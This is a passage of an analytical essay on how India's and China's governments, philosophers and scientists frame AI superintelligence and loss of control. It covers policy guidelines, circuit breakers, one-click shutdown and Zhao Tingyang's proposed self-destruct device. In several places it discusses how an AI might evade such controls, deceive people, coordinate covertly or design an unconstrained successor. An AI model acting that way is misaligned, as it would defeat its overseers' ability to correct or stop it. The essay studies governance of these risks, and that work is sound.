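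His programme is called MANAV, which means "human". The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. Sovereignty here means that data belongs to those who generate it. The programme is mainly about who owns AI, who benefits from it and whether it is lawful. Only the promise of "robust oversight", under accountable governance, is very relevant to AI escaping human control.

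### Loss of control as a problem of public order

The government's written policy is more cautious than the speech. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The introduction mentions experts who think AI will outperform people in fields such as scientific research within a decade, and raises the question of what that would mean for governance.

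The committee's answer begins with seven principles, called *sutras*, which it adapted from a Reserve Bank of India report on finance. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, all other things being equal. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone would say that this condition isn't met.

The committee saw no need for a separate AI law. It wanted India to assess risks using empirical evidence of harm, and proposed a national database of AI incidents to collect that evidence. The definition of an incident comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and covers events that lead to a specific harm. A model's failed attempt to escape its developers' control during a test might not qualify.

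Evidence of past harm helps regulators deal with fraud and discrimination, which happen often enough to learn from, but it is much less useful for a disaster that could happen only once. The committee partly makes up for this by recommending foresight research and simulation exercises.

The guidelines nevertheless list loss of control as one of six main categories of risk. They warn that advanced systems might create secret ways of communicating and work together, which could cause "disruptive loss of control". The committee recommends human review at critical decision points. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers. The document relies mostly on voluntary measures, but here it recommends that the authorities require human oversight and other safeguards, especially for critical infrastructure.

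| | Bostrom, 2014 | *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What do they expect? | A superintelligence that may have the wrong goals | AI systems that change unpredictably or coordinate in secret |
| When? | No fixed date | No date for losing control, though AI may outperform people in some fields within a decade |
| Whom does it threaten or save? | It threatens everyone, though success would bring huge benefits | It threatens public order and safety, but its benefits should reach every citizen |
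| Who should act? | Researchers, by solving the problem of control first | Indian regulators and companies, while AI spreads through the economy |

The committee kept the idea that machines may escape control, but it described the threat as one to public order rather than to humanity. Public order is also a legal term in India. The constitution makes it the responsibility of the individual states and allows the government to restrict speech to protect it. The term fits a riot or a failed power grid, but people would not normally use it to describe human extinction.

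Bank regulators and electricity companies can start work on the new version without settling whether superintelligence is possible, which is a practical advantage. The version's weakness is that it assumes the circuit breaker will still work. Vinge and Bostrom doubted that people could contain a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and the guidelines don't discuss that case.

The government has funded the hopeful part of its AI policy. By August 2025 it was making more than 38,000 specialised AI chips available to researchers and companies at subsidised prices, and supporting four start-ups that were building Indian models. It has also set up an AI Safety Institute to work on the risks.

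### The critics of both stories

Sushant Kumar, who teaches public policy at O.P. Jindal Global University, argues in Policy Circle's *AI hype risks misguided policy choices for India* that talk of an existential threat is another form of hype, because it accepts the industry's exaggerated account of AI's powers. He would rather the government dealt with job losses, students who can no longer write without help, and data centres that use up local water. Unlike Modi, he also objects to large budgets based on speculation about AI's benefits.

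Kumar dismisses the complete replacement of human labour as hype and expects AI to take decades to transform the economy. But he also cites a survey according to which automation threatens 68% of Indian white-collar jobs within five years, which contradicts his slow timeline if the figure is even roughly right.

The idea that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, comes from two researchers at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Indian critics who use it against American narratives about superintelligence are therefore also relying on an American idea. In *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), a podcast episode from the think tank Carnegie India, Kapoor argued that current systems were not on course for general intelligence and that even a very capable system would gain power only if people and institutions gave it some. The first claim has looked weaker since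 then, as have Grba's similar doubts. The second is harder to dismiss, although companies keep giving AI agents more power.

Other Indians object to the suggestion that their country ignored the largest risks. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. Carnegie India promoted a later interview with him as a correction to the claim that India had set aside the dangers of the most advanced models. He has since joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

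### Religion or development?

The government's statements show little sign that Hindu ideas of time explain its optimism. Neither Modi's speech nor the guidelines mention yugas, Kalki or rebirth. They discuss farmers, rural clinics and lessons in local languages. Modi gave the summit a Sanskrit motto meaning "welfare for all, happiness for all", and the committee called its principles sutras, but the religious references go no further. The guidelines look forward to a transformed India in 2047, two years after Kurzweil's Singularity, but that year is the hundredth anniversary of independence and the government's deadline for becoming a developed country.

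Development policy explains more of India's response to these narratives than Hindu ideas of time do. Kumar estimates that India needs about 8 million new jobs a year, and the guidelines criticize a few global companies' control of the most important chips, data and models. The government therefore has strong reasons to spread AI quickly and to suspect that a worldwide slowdown would preserve other countries' lead. Kumar describes the public's high trust in AI as a postcolonial belief that technology is the main driver of development.

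However, religion and development are partly linked in India. Geraci learned that nationalists under British rule had treated science as religious work for the salvation of the nation, and that scientists still talk this way. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, who was not religious, called dams the temples of modern India. Modi has promoted the belief that ancient Indians had modern technology. Religious language may therefore make the government's programme more appealing, even if economic needs determine its content.

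A better test would be to compare India with developing countries where other religions predominate. If their governments also present AI mainly as an opportunity and treat loss of control as a problem for regulators, there is little reason to attribute India's position to Hinduism.

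## China: how readers and philosophers received the superintelligence debate

American warnings about superintelligence can reach Chinese readers within a day. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) collects 61 sources from mainland China that discuss four recent essays by Western writers, all of whom expect superintelligence within a few years. Duff, a British diplomat who reads Chinese, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

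| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Probable readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should stay ahead with an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
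| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | The United States and China race to build superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings several grave risks, but people can defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Aschenbrenner's essay got a second round of attention about a year after it came out because of his hedge fund's returns. Most of the coverage came from financial news sites and from technology accounts on the messaging app WeChat. State media took little interest. The Paper, a state-owned news site, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

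Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay they described. Duff calls the general pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", but it is hard to infer sympathy from neutrality, since a journalist can summarise a prediction accurately without accepting or resisting it. The clearest alarm came from a user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, who compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

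Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. It appeared in 60% of the sources on *AI 2027* and 18% of those on Amodei's essay. This may be because the race is the plot of *AI 2027* and so is hard to leave out of a summary, while Amodei's criticism of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is easier to remove. The financial news provider Wall Street News translated nearly all of his essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the CCP as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

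These edits adapt the story, though nobody argued for changing it. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of China, partly because he fears what its government would do with powerful AI. Readers of the edited versions still learn that machines may escape control and that tyrants may misuse them, but not which government he has in mind.

### What self-censorship explains

An earlier study, which Duff cites, looked at nine Chinese articles, videos and discussions of *AI 2027*, most from the first few days after its release in April 2025. It found the same omissions. A widely republished article gave a timeline of the forecast but removed every reference to China, including those to a Chinese AI company that plays a large part in the plot.

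But the earlier study described a more divided audience. On Zhihu, some people took the forecast seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions about AI progress had been good. Others called it semi-science fiction, suspected that it was meant to influence American policy, or complained that it was hostile to China. Publishers mostly summarised the forecast, while forum users argued about it, so the 85% figure probably describes publishers' habits better than readers' opinions.

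Self-censorship is a good explanation for the missing passages. The *AI 2027* website was accessible in China even though it describes a possible coup against the Party, so the censors had apparently not banned the forecast. Writers with large audiences cut the sensitive parts anyway, while some obscure ones kept them. One blogger lightly disguised China as "East Big". Another presented the forecast as science fiction and kept the theft of American models and the threat to Taiwan, but that post had only 24 views.

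Duff suggests, as a second reason, that editors may have thought their readers preferred technology to geopolitics. This would help explain why *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence, attracted so little coverage. The two motives are hard to separate because they lead to the same cuts.

Neither motive explains why some Chinese readers find the danger itself unconvincing. The article that removed China from the timeline was still headlined with the claim that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn humans into "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. Its editors evidently thought they could publish a story about the end of human control. Chinese readers therefore had plenty of opportunity to take the story seriously, and those who dismissed it must have had other reasons.

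### Zhao Tingyang's three conditions

Some Chinese philosophers were worried about superintelligence years before these essays appeared. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is the best known. Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, introduced English readers to a long essay in which Zhao distinguished four nearer problems from the risk to humanity's existence. The nearer ones were a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's growing estrangement from each other, and AI weapons. Zhao developed the larger argument in a 2022 book, which Zhou, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, reviewed. It goes roughly as follows:

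1. Ability alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. People build machines to outperform them, and a program that beats everyone at the board game Go threatens nobody.
2. Existing computers work within rules that people gave them. If someone asks for the last digit of pi, a computer will calculate forever, while a person will see that the task is hopeless and stop.
3. A machine that could reflect on itself could also change its own rules. If it invented a language as flexible as human language, it could use it to reinterpret and redefine every other program.
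4. Such a machine could rewrite society's rules for its own benefit, and humanity might not survive.
5. People are unlikely to hold back in time, because what is rational for each of them separately may be disastrous for all of them together.

Zhao compares the builders of such a machine to God, who gave people free will but remained far more powerful than they were, whereas humans would be creating something more powerful than themselves. He traces the wish to build it to the modern belief that people can remake themselves as they like, which he thinks grew out of medieval Christian thought. Like Geraci and Noble, he therefore traces the Western dream to religion, but he doesn't conclude that the danger is imaginary.

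The weakest parts of the argument are its second step and Zhao's belief that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness. Bostrom's paperclip machine could escape control without reflecting on its existence, because it needs only a goal and enough skill to stop people from interfering. Zhao's claim that AI couldn't create anything new also looks wrong now that AI produces original mathematics.

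Zhao sets three conditions for safety. The first is practically limitless energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines don't have to compete for it. This would remove one reason for conflict, but a machine with an open-ended goal might also need land and raw materials, and it would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

The second is a device that destroys the AI if it tries to modify its own programming. But AI companies now want their systems to help build better ones, so their business plans include the act that should set off the device. An AI could also leave its own program alone and design a separate successor without the device.

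The third condition is a political world order that includes everyone and therefore has no outsiders, which Zhao bases on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". According to Zhou, Zhao believes only such a system could control the capital and power behind risky technologies, by using global authority to limit what anyone may do. Without something like it, a country that installed the self-destruct device could still fall victim to another country's AI.

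But somebody would have to run this system, and an authority strong enough to stop every laboratory on Earth would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Chinese and American officials would probably disagree about whom to trust with that power. MIRI's call for governments to halt AI development faces much the same problem. Zhao adapts Bostrom's argument by attributing the danger to self-awareness and relying mainly on a new political order to address it.

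### Fudan's contract with the machines

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by Yang Qingfeng, has more recently tried to make superintelligence a respectable subject for Chinese philosophers. In April 2025 it presented a report subtitled *Minority Report*, because few people yet shared the group's view that superintelligence was a real and approaching problem. In *ASI* (short for "artificial superintelligence"), Yang (2025) traced the idea through Good, Moravec and Bostrom. The Chinese writers name their American and British sources, whereas historians of the Russian case have to guess who read whom.

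In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), Yang argued that the path from today's AI to general intelligence and then superintelligence has breaks in it, rather than being continuous as many people expect. In his account, AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent, it becomes something that knows things in its own right, and finally it confronts people as a new kind of being.

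The group's next report, Yang, Chen and colleagues' *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), borrows Zhao's term "ontological event", roughly an event that changes how people exist. It also draws on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk to describe the risk as "spherical", meaning that superintelligence would transform the whole setting in which people live. On this view, regulators can't deal with superintelligence merely by sorting AI products into levels of risk, as EU law does.

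Yang and colleagues propose that humans and machines enter into contracts. Software using a four-valued logic would monitor their dealings for ethical conflicts and suspend any it found. Such logics usually add "both" and "neither" to "true" and "false", which lets a machine record a contradiction without resolving it. People would then make the final decision.

This could work well for a machine that already accepts human decisions, but it is less clear why a superintelligence would keep the agreement. Yang and colleagues themselves point out that a state may leave an alliance once it becomes strong enough. They hope to avoid this with what they call a positive contract, one not based merely on necessity, but a machine far stronger than its human partners would be in the same position as that state.

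Other Chinese academics expect something less dramatic. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a review based on research by Google DeepMind, considers a single, sudden intelligence explosion unlikely. It predicts continuous social change driven by a series of AI breakthroughs, with shortages of data and energy slowing the process. The political scientist Zheng Yongnian warned instead, in *Social order in age of artificial intelligence* (2025), that people who rely on AI are damaging their own minds, and that AI could end up as the sheepdog of a human flock.

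### Heaven, humanity and the companion machine

A popular explanation for China's calm is that its culture doesn't regard technology as an enemy. A New York Times article brought this explanation to a large audience in September 2026, and the Straits Times reprinted the article as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). According to a Russian summary by the news site Minval, the article quoted Liang Fang of Concordia, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that Chinese culture emphasises the "unity of heaven and humanity". In this view, everything, including AI, comes from nature, so people see technology more as a companion than as a destroyer.

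Bing Song, who directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, had already made the argument in more detail. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, gave three reasons why there had been less panic in China than in the West:

- Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above the rest of nature, so a more capable being would be less of a shock.
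- The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic, teaches that everything constantly changes, so uncertainty is normal.
- All three traditions tell people to examine and improve themselves, which suggests that the main problem is human behaviour and not the machine.

The eleventh-century Confucian scholar Zhang Zai called heaven his father, earth his mother, other people his brothers and all other things his "companions". One of the Chinese essays from Song's project, listed in the Berggruen Institute's contents list, has a title that adapts this line to AI.

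Song makes the argument more carefully than people who repeat it. She writes that non-anthropocentrism, the refusal to put humans at the centre, is "probably" a reason for the calm. She admits that AI is not a natural development in the usual sense, so respect for nature could be a reason to restrain it. She also says that a human-centred outlook is still common in rapidly industrialising China, which makes it harder to explain Chinese engineers' attitudes with the *Book of Changes*.

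The philosophers in her own project disagree with each other. In *Context and Inquiry*, her introduction to the English edition of their essays, Song describes their views:

- Chenyang Li, a Confucian, would include AI among the things that people should appreciate, and would promote it if it learned to make ethical decisions.
- Chunsong Gan, also a Confucian, is horrified by the prospect of robots with their own goals, and fears that technology will destroy the family ties on which Confucian ethics depends.
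- Fei Gai, who writes from the standpoint of Daoist religion, hopes superintelligence will help people become immortal, and imagines a new class of "Digital Celestials".
- Robin Wang, a Daoist philosopher, thinks that an AI that wiped out humans or cut them off from nature would be contrary to the *Dao*, the underlying way of the universe.
- Fenghe Liu, who draws on Buddhism, denies that a machine could ever be conscious.

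Zhao also took part, and wanted people to stop developing any AI that could reflect on itself. Confucians can therefore disagree about AI as sharply as Hindus can, since their tradition supports both treating AI as a companion and warning against it.

The argument also has a logical gap, because a person can believe that humans and machines belong to one universe and still think the machines might kill everyone. Smallpox and earthquakes come from nature too, and people in China don't consider them companions. The belief may make it less upsetting for humans to lose their special status, but the American warnings are mostly about humans losing control and dying.

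The Chinese philosophers Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, also argue that humans and AI could live together in harmony, but they do so without appealing to heaven. They rely on game theory, evolutionary theory and functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. All three would be familiar to Western philosophers.

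The first word of the Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, also means human labour, according to a fieldwork-based essay from Urbanomic (2023). People in the industry joke that AI is all *rengong* and no *zhineng*, all labour and no intelligence, because it relies on so many workers to label data. The essay concludes that the Chinese concept of AI centres on humans. That conclusion fits badly with Song's first reason, although a joke about workers isn't strong evidence of how people view the universe.

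Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, offers a simpler explanation. Chinese companies have less computing power and have made slower progress, so they expect it to be a long time before AI rapidly improves itself. People worry less about distant dangers, whatever their philosophy. This explanation can also be tested. If Chinese companies catch up and their researchers become more anxious, ancient philosophy can't be the cause, because it will not have changed.

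The most serious objection to the cultural explanation is that it turns a long argument among Chinese thinkers into a national character. *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, the introduction to a special issue of a science fiction journal, criticises treating China as a single technological vision. It adds that Chinese authors have to cater to Western assumptions if they want readers abroad to understand them. A Chinese expert is under similar pressure when a foreign reporter asks about cultural differences. A summary above the reprinted New York Times article, labelled as AI-generated, presents Liang's explanation as a fact about Chinese culture as a whole: "Chinese culture sees AI as a part of nature, not a destructive force".

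### What technologists read

The people who build AI in China have read Californian writers at least as much as Confucius. *The China Tech Canon*, by Afra Wang, describes the books that shaped Chinese technology founders. Lei Jun, who founded the phone and car maker Xiaomi, lost sleep as a student in 1987 after reading *Fire in the Valley*, a history of the early personal computer industry. Wang Xing, who founded the delivery company Meituan, often recommends *Zero to One* by the American investor Peter Thiel. The creator of WeChat told his product managers that their knowledge was incomplete without *Out of Control* by Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the American magazine *Wired*.

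Wang also describes a "red canon" and a "grey canon". Founders use Mao's writings as a manual for organising sales staff and winning customers in smaller cities before larger ones. Confucius, Laozi and the Legalists, a school that believed in strict rewards and punishments, influence how founders think about hierarchy and authority. In her account the classics mainly teach people how to run an organisation, and she does not mention the unity of heaven and humanity.

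She doesn't list Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky either. This fits Chan's view that fear of extinction is not part of Chinese technology culture, though it is weak evidence because she was describing what inspires entrepreneurs. The closest her list comes to that fear is Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, a series of novels in which aliens threaten to destroy humanity. Business people and policy experts use its vocabulary, including the "chain of suspicion", in which two civilisations can never be sure of each other's intentions, and the "technological explosion", in which a weak civilisation suddenly overtakes a strong one.

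The best-known work of Chinese science fiction is about extinction, and its admirers include the people who supposedly find such stories foreign. But its danger comes from rival civilisations rather than from a machine that people have built. Someone who thinks in these terms might worry more about another country's superintelligence than about superintelligence in general.

### Scientists and companies

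Several senior Chinese scientists have publicly warned about advanced AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of them, mostly through speeches and articles in Chinese. These were meant for Chinese audiences, so it is unlikely that the scientists were only trying to reassure foreigners. They had to stay within the Party's limits, but experts have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not settled on a view. Some may also want to be seen as part of a global group of visionaries.

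Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 that machines could surpass the human brain and improve themselves. He was hopeful but said it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils". He has repeatedly predicted human-level AI for about 2045. In 2023 he signed an American open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but later said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. His institute has produced little research on such defenses.

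Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed that AI safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. The rule is hard to apply because there is no common unit for measuring the two. His laboratory also does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of quite primitive machines, though they had expected this to happen only when machines became as intelligent as humans. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, which is a more modest claim than Bostrom's. He has also warned of catastrophe if machines develop "subjective consciousness". Zhang is chief scientist at a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise these problems.

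Zhao and Zhang both link the danger to consciousness, as does a 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote. American writers more often stress that an unconscious machine could be just as deadly. Part of this difference may come from translation. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhang's phrase probably refers to long-term goals, strategic planning and a machine's awareness of its own situation. If so, his view is much closer to Bostrom's than the English wording implies.

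Company leaders have taken up the hopeful side of the superintelligence story. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, told its annual conference that human-level AI was practically certain and that AI would then go on to surpass humans and improve itself. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) called this the first time that a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Alibaba also had a commercial interest in Wu's prediction, because it sells the cloud computing that such systems would need.

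Some of their employees are gloomier. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates long passages from it. Liu expected AI to match or surpass him within a year at the specialised programming he loved. He kept working on AI because he thought other companies would develop the same technology and end his career anyway. Yudkowsky is familiar with the same reasoning from American laboratories.

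Liu saw two possible futures. One was communism, in which AI makes everybody better off, though he stopped describing it because he was worried about the censors. The other was the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He thought Anthropic would bring about the second, and compared leaving it in control of the most advanced AI to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. He accepted that AI would become superhuman, but the threat he saw was monopoly, which he wanted to counter with cheap, open AI from companies like DeepSeek.

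Online commenters overwhelmingly supported Liu, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. In January, AI Era, one of the most popular technology accounts on WeChat, had described Amodei as "gentle and elegant" in its summary of *The Adolescence of Technology*. ChinaTalk attributes the anger to Chinese technologists discovering that some Americans really believe they are fighting a new Cold War. Many Chinese versions of Amodei's essay had omitted his views on the Chinese government, which may have delayed that discovery for some readers.

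## China: loss of control as a matter of state security

At a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023, two Chinese speakers described the danger very differently. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that AI might cause human extinction and said that nobody had given a superintelligence practical reasons to protect people. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Both statements come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which MIRI compiled to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it isn't a balanced sample of Chinese opinion.

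Chinese policy has mostly followed the ambassador's version. Officials talk about *shikong*, "loss of control", an everyday word that people also use for a skidding car or an angry crowd. A regulator can try to prevent *shikong* without deciding whether humanity might die out. But the word is so broad that it is hard to tell how much of the extinction story officials accept when they use it.

### The scientists' association

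*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces concern about catastrophic risks in China to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The subject became more respectable in 2023 because Yi Zeng and other Chinese experts signed the *Statement on AI Risk* and China took part in an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Britain and the United States then set up government institutes to test advanced models, and some well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart.

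Three of them were especially influential. Fu Ying had been a vice minister of foreign affairs. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In February 2025 they and their colleagues launched the China AI Safety and Development Association on the sidelines of a summit in Paris. In its Chinese name, "development" comes before "safety".

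The association is a network of existing institutions, including the Beijing academy that Huang Tiejun chairs and Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singer and colleagues think a network suited the government because the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. The most surprising member is a centre that has done little work on AI, an industrial development centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It may be there to balance the people who worry about safety.

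Some members test models, for example to see whether the models would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The association itself mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Singer and colleagues believe its experts are genuinely worried, but the government supports them largely because it wants to take part in international discussions.

Some of these experts accept a story close to the American one. Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and in April 2026 Yi Zeng told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. MIRI names both among the association's leaders. They have a prominent platform, but the association cannot require Chinese companies to run any tests.

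### Framework 2.0

In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. The framework covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

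The framework uses "loss of control" in two senses. In one passage it means losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might obtain from an AI model. The model in this case does exactly what its users ask, and the framework suggests keeping such knowledge out of its training data.

The other meaning is closer to Bostrom's. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that people should keep "final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the framework recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control", so that somebody can stop the system immediately. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the new version had brought existential risks into policy. His examples were AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable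 behaviour.

The Indian committee also recommended circuit breakers two months later. Since the two countries have very different political systems, the shared choice probably reflects engineering habits more than communism or Chinese philosophy. In either country, circuit breakers may fail when people need them. The Chinese business magazine Caixin covered this problem in July 2026, when it discussed a "one-click shutdown" paradox with an expert. She thought AI needed the approach of aviation safety, and preferred planning how to recover from accidents to chasing a perfectly harmless model.

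The framework isn't legally binding, but it may lead to rules that are. Four months after the first version came out in 2024, one of the two bodies drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, the same body invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The framework would grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it.

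China's binding AI rules have so far dealt mainly with politically sensitive content. Sheehan and Singer expect this to continue and think Chinese leaders still give development more weight than risk. But they argue that the framework is mainly for a Chinese audience. Its publishers released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative. This makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts think than a speech to foreigners would be.

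### Xi's warning

President Xi Jinping gave the idea much greater authority on 17 July 2026, when he called on countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always remain under human control. He also asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think.

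Xi's speech is an adaptation by the rule used for the other cases. He accepted that AI might escape human control, gave no date for this, and wanted governments to act through a consensus-based global framework.

The speech also had a diplomatic purpose. The day before, according to the Global Times, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had promoted. Warning about a danger that no country can handle alone helps make the case for such an organisation. The warning could still be sincere, since a leader who was really worried would presumably want one too.

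Chinese writers have since used Xi's words when discussing more ordinary subjects. In November the People's Daily, the Party newspaper, quoted his question about thinking machines in an article on cybersecurity.

### September 2026

In September, Chinese reactions depended on what the Americans were asking for. On 8 September the American news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, repeated the story for Chinese readers under a headline calling it a "Doomsday Warning". According to the translation in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026), the article opened with a straightforward summary that included the researchers' caveat that the danger was not imminent.

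On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown, which he combined with tighter controls on selling chips to China. The next day the Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". It objected to three of his proposals in particular:

- a ban on selling China high-performance AI chips and the equipment to make them;
- a crackdown on *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one;
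- better protection against the theft of AI models.

American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

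The Global Times described technology escaping control as a problem for all humanity, and argued that shutting China out would make this more likely. It may have accepted its opponent's premise about the danger only to win the argument. But three days earlier it had reported a more frightening prediction without this anger, so its main objection was probably to the restrictions on China.

The state security minister, Chen Yixin, also published an article on 13 September, in a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration runs. He listed six risks, which the financial site JRJ reproduced:

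1. *Political security.* Hostile forces could use deepfakes, AI-generated text and fake accounts to spread rumours and stir up opposition.
2. *Cyberattacks.* AI finds software flaws and writes malicious programs much faster. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. *Spying and leaks.* Foreign agencies can use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users send sensitive data to foreign AI products.
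4. *Technological monopoly.* Countries with an advantage invoke national security to keep others from getting advanced technology. He did not name the United States.
5. *Social governance.* Opaque algorithms can increase bias and make it unclear who is responsible for a decision, and the law can't keep up.
6. *War.* AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a central one.

The list includes neither human extinction nor an AI that escapes human control. The closest item is in the third group, where Chen mentioned AI agents that outsiders could take over remotely. The threat there is still a person taking control, and most of his examples blame a foreign enemy or rival.

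Chen, China's security chief, doesn't mention loss of control, but his list is weak evidence that he doesn't believe in that danger. His view should be treated as unknown. His ministry catches spies, and an official would naturally write about his own responsibilities. He probably wasn't answering the Americans either. The Hong Kong news site etnet reported that the article was also in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026, so he may have written it before their warnings. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports no mention of the proposed slowdown in Chen's article.

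His remedies included a national platform for monitoring AI, regular safety guidance, and more research on chips and basic software, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He wanted China to watch AI more closely while developing it faster. In the article's opening, which Cowhig also translated, he called innovation the main driving force and security the baseline.

The foreign ministry replied twice, condemning "fear-mongering" on the following Monday and asking for safeguards on Tuesday. The Chinese and US governments kept talking. After Xi met President Trump later in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The Chinese account of that meeting said the two countries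 should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The phrase was nearly identical to one in Xi's July speech, so it had probably become an official formula. It may also have referred mainly to military uses of AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement included this. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Neither commitment would prevent a country from losing control of a civilian system.

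### Pulling the plug

The New York Times article that The Straits Times reprinted also gave a political explanation for Chinese calm. If an AI went rogue, Beijing could cut the power, black out the internet and arrest the people responsible. In Minval's Russian summary of the article, one interviewee asks how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer is a threat to it, when officials can switch off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones.

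The Chinese state has this kind of power. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, it cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. A government that can do that would have a real advantage against something like the swarm of agents that Amodei described, at least if the swarm were in China and officials knew about it.

Those conditions may not hold. If Yao is right that advanced models will deceive people, officials might not learn about the problem until it is too late. They might also hesitate to act, because a shutdown becomes more expensive as more of the economy relies on AI. Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China were already using AI products.

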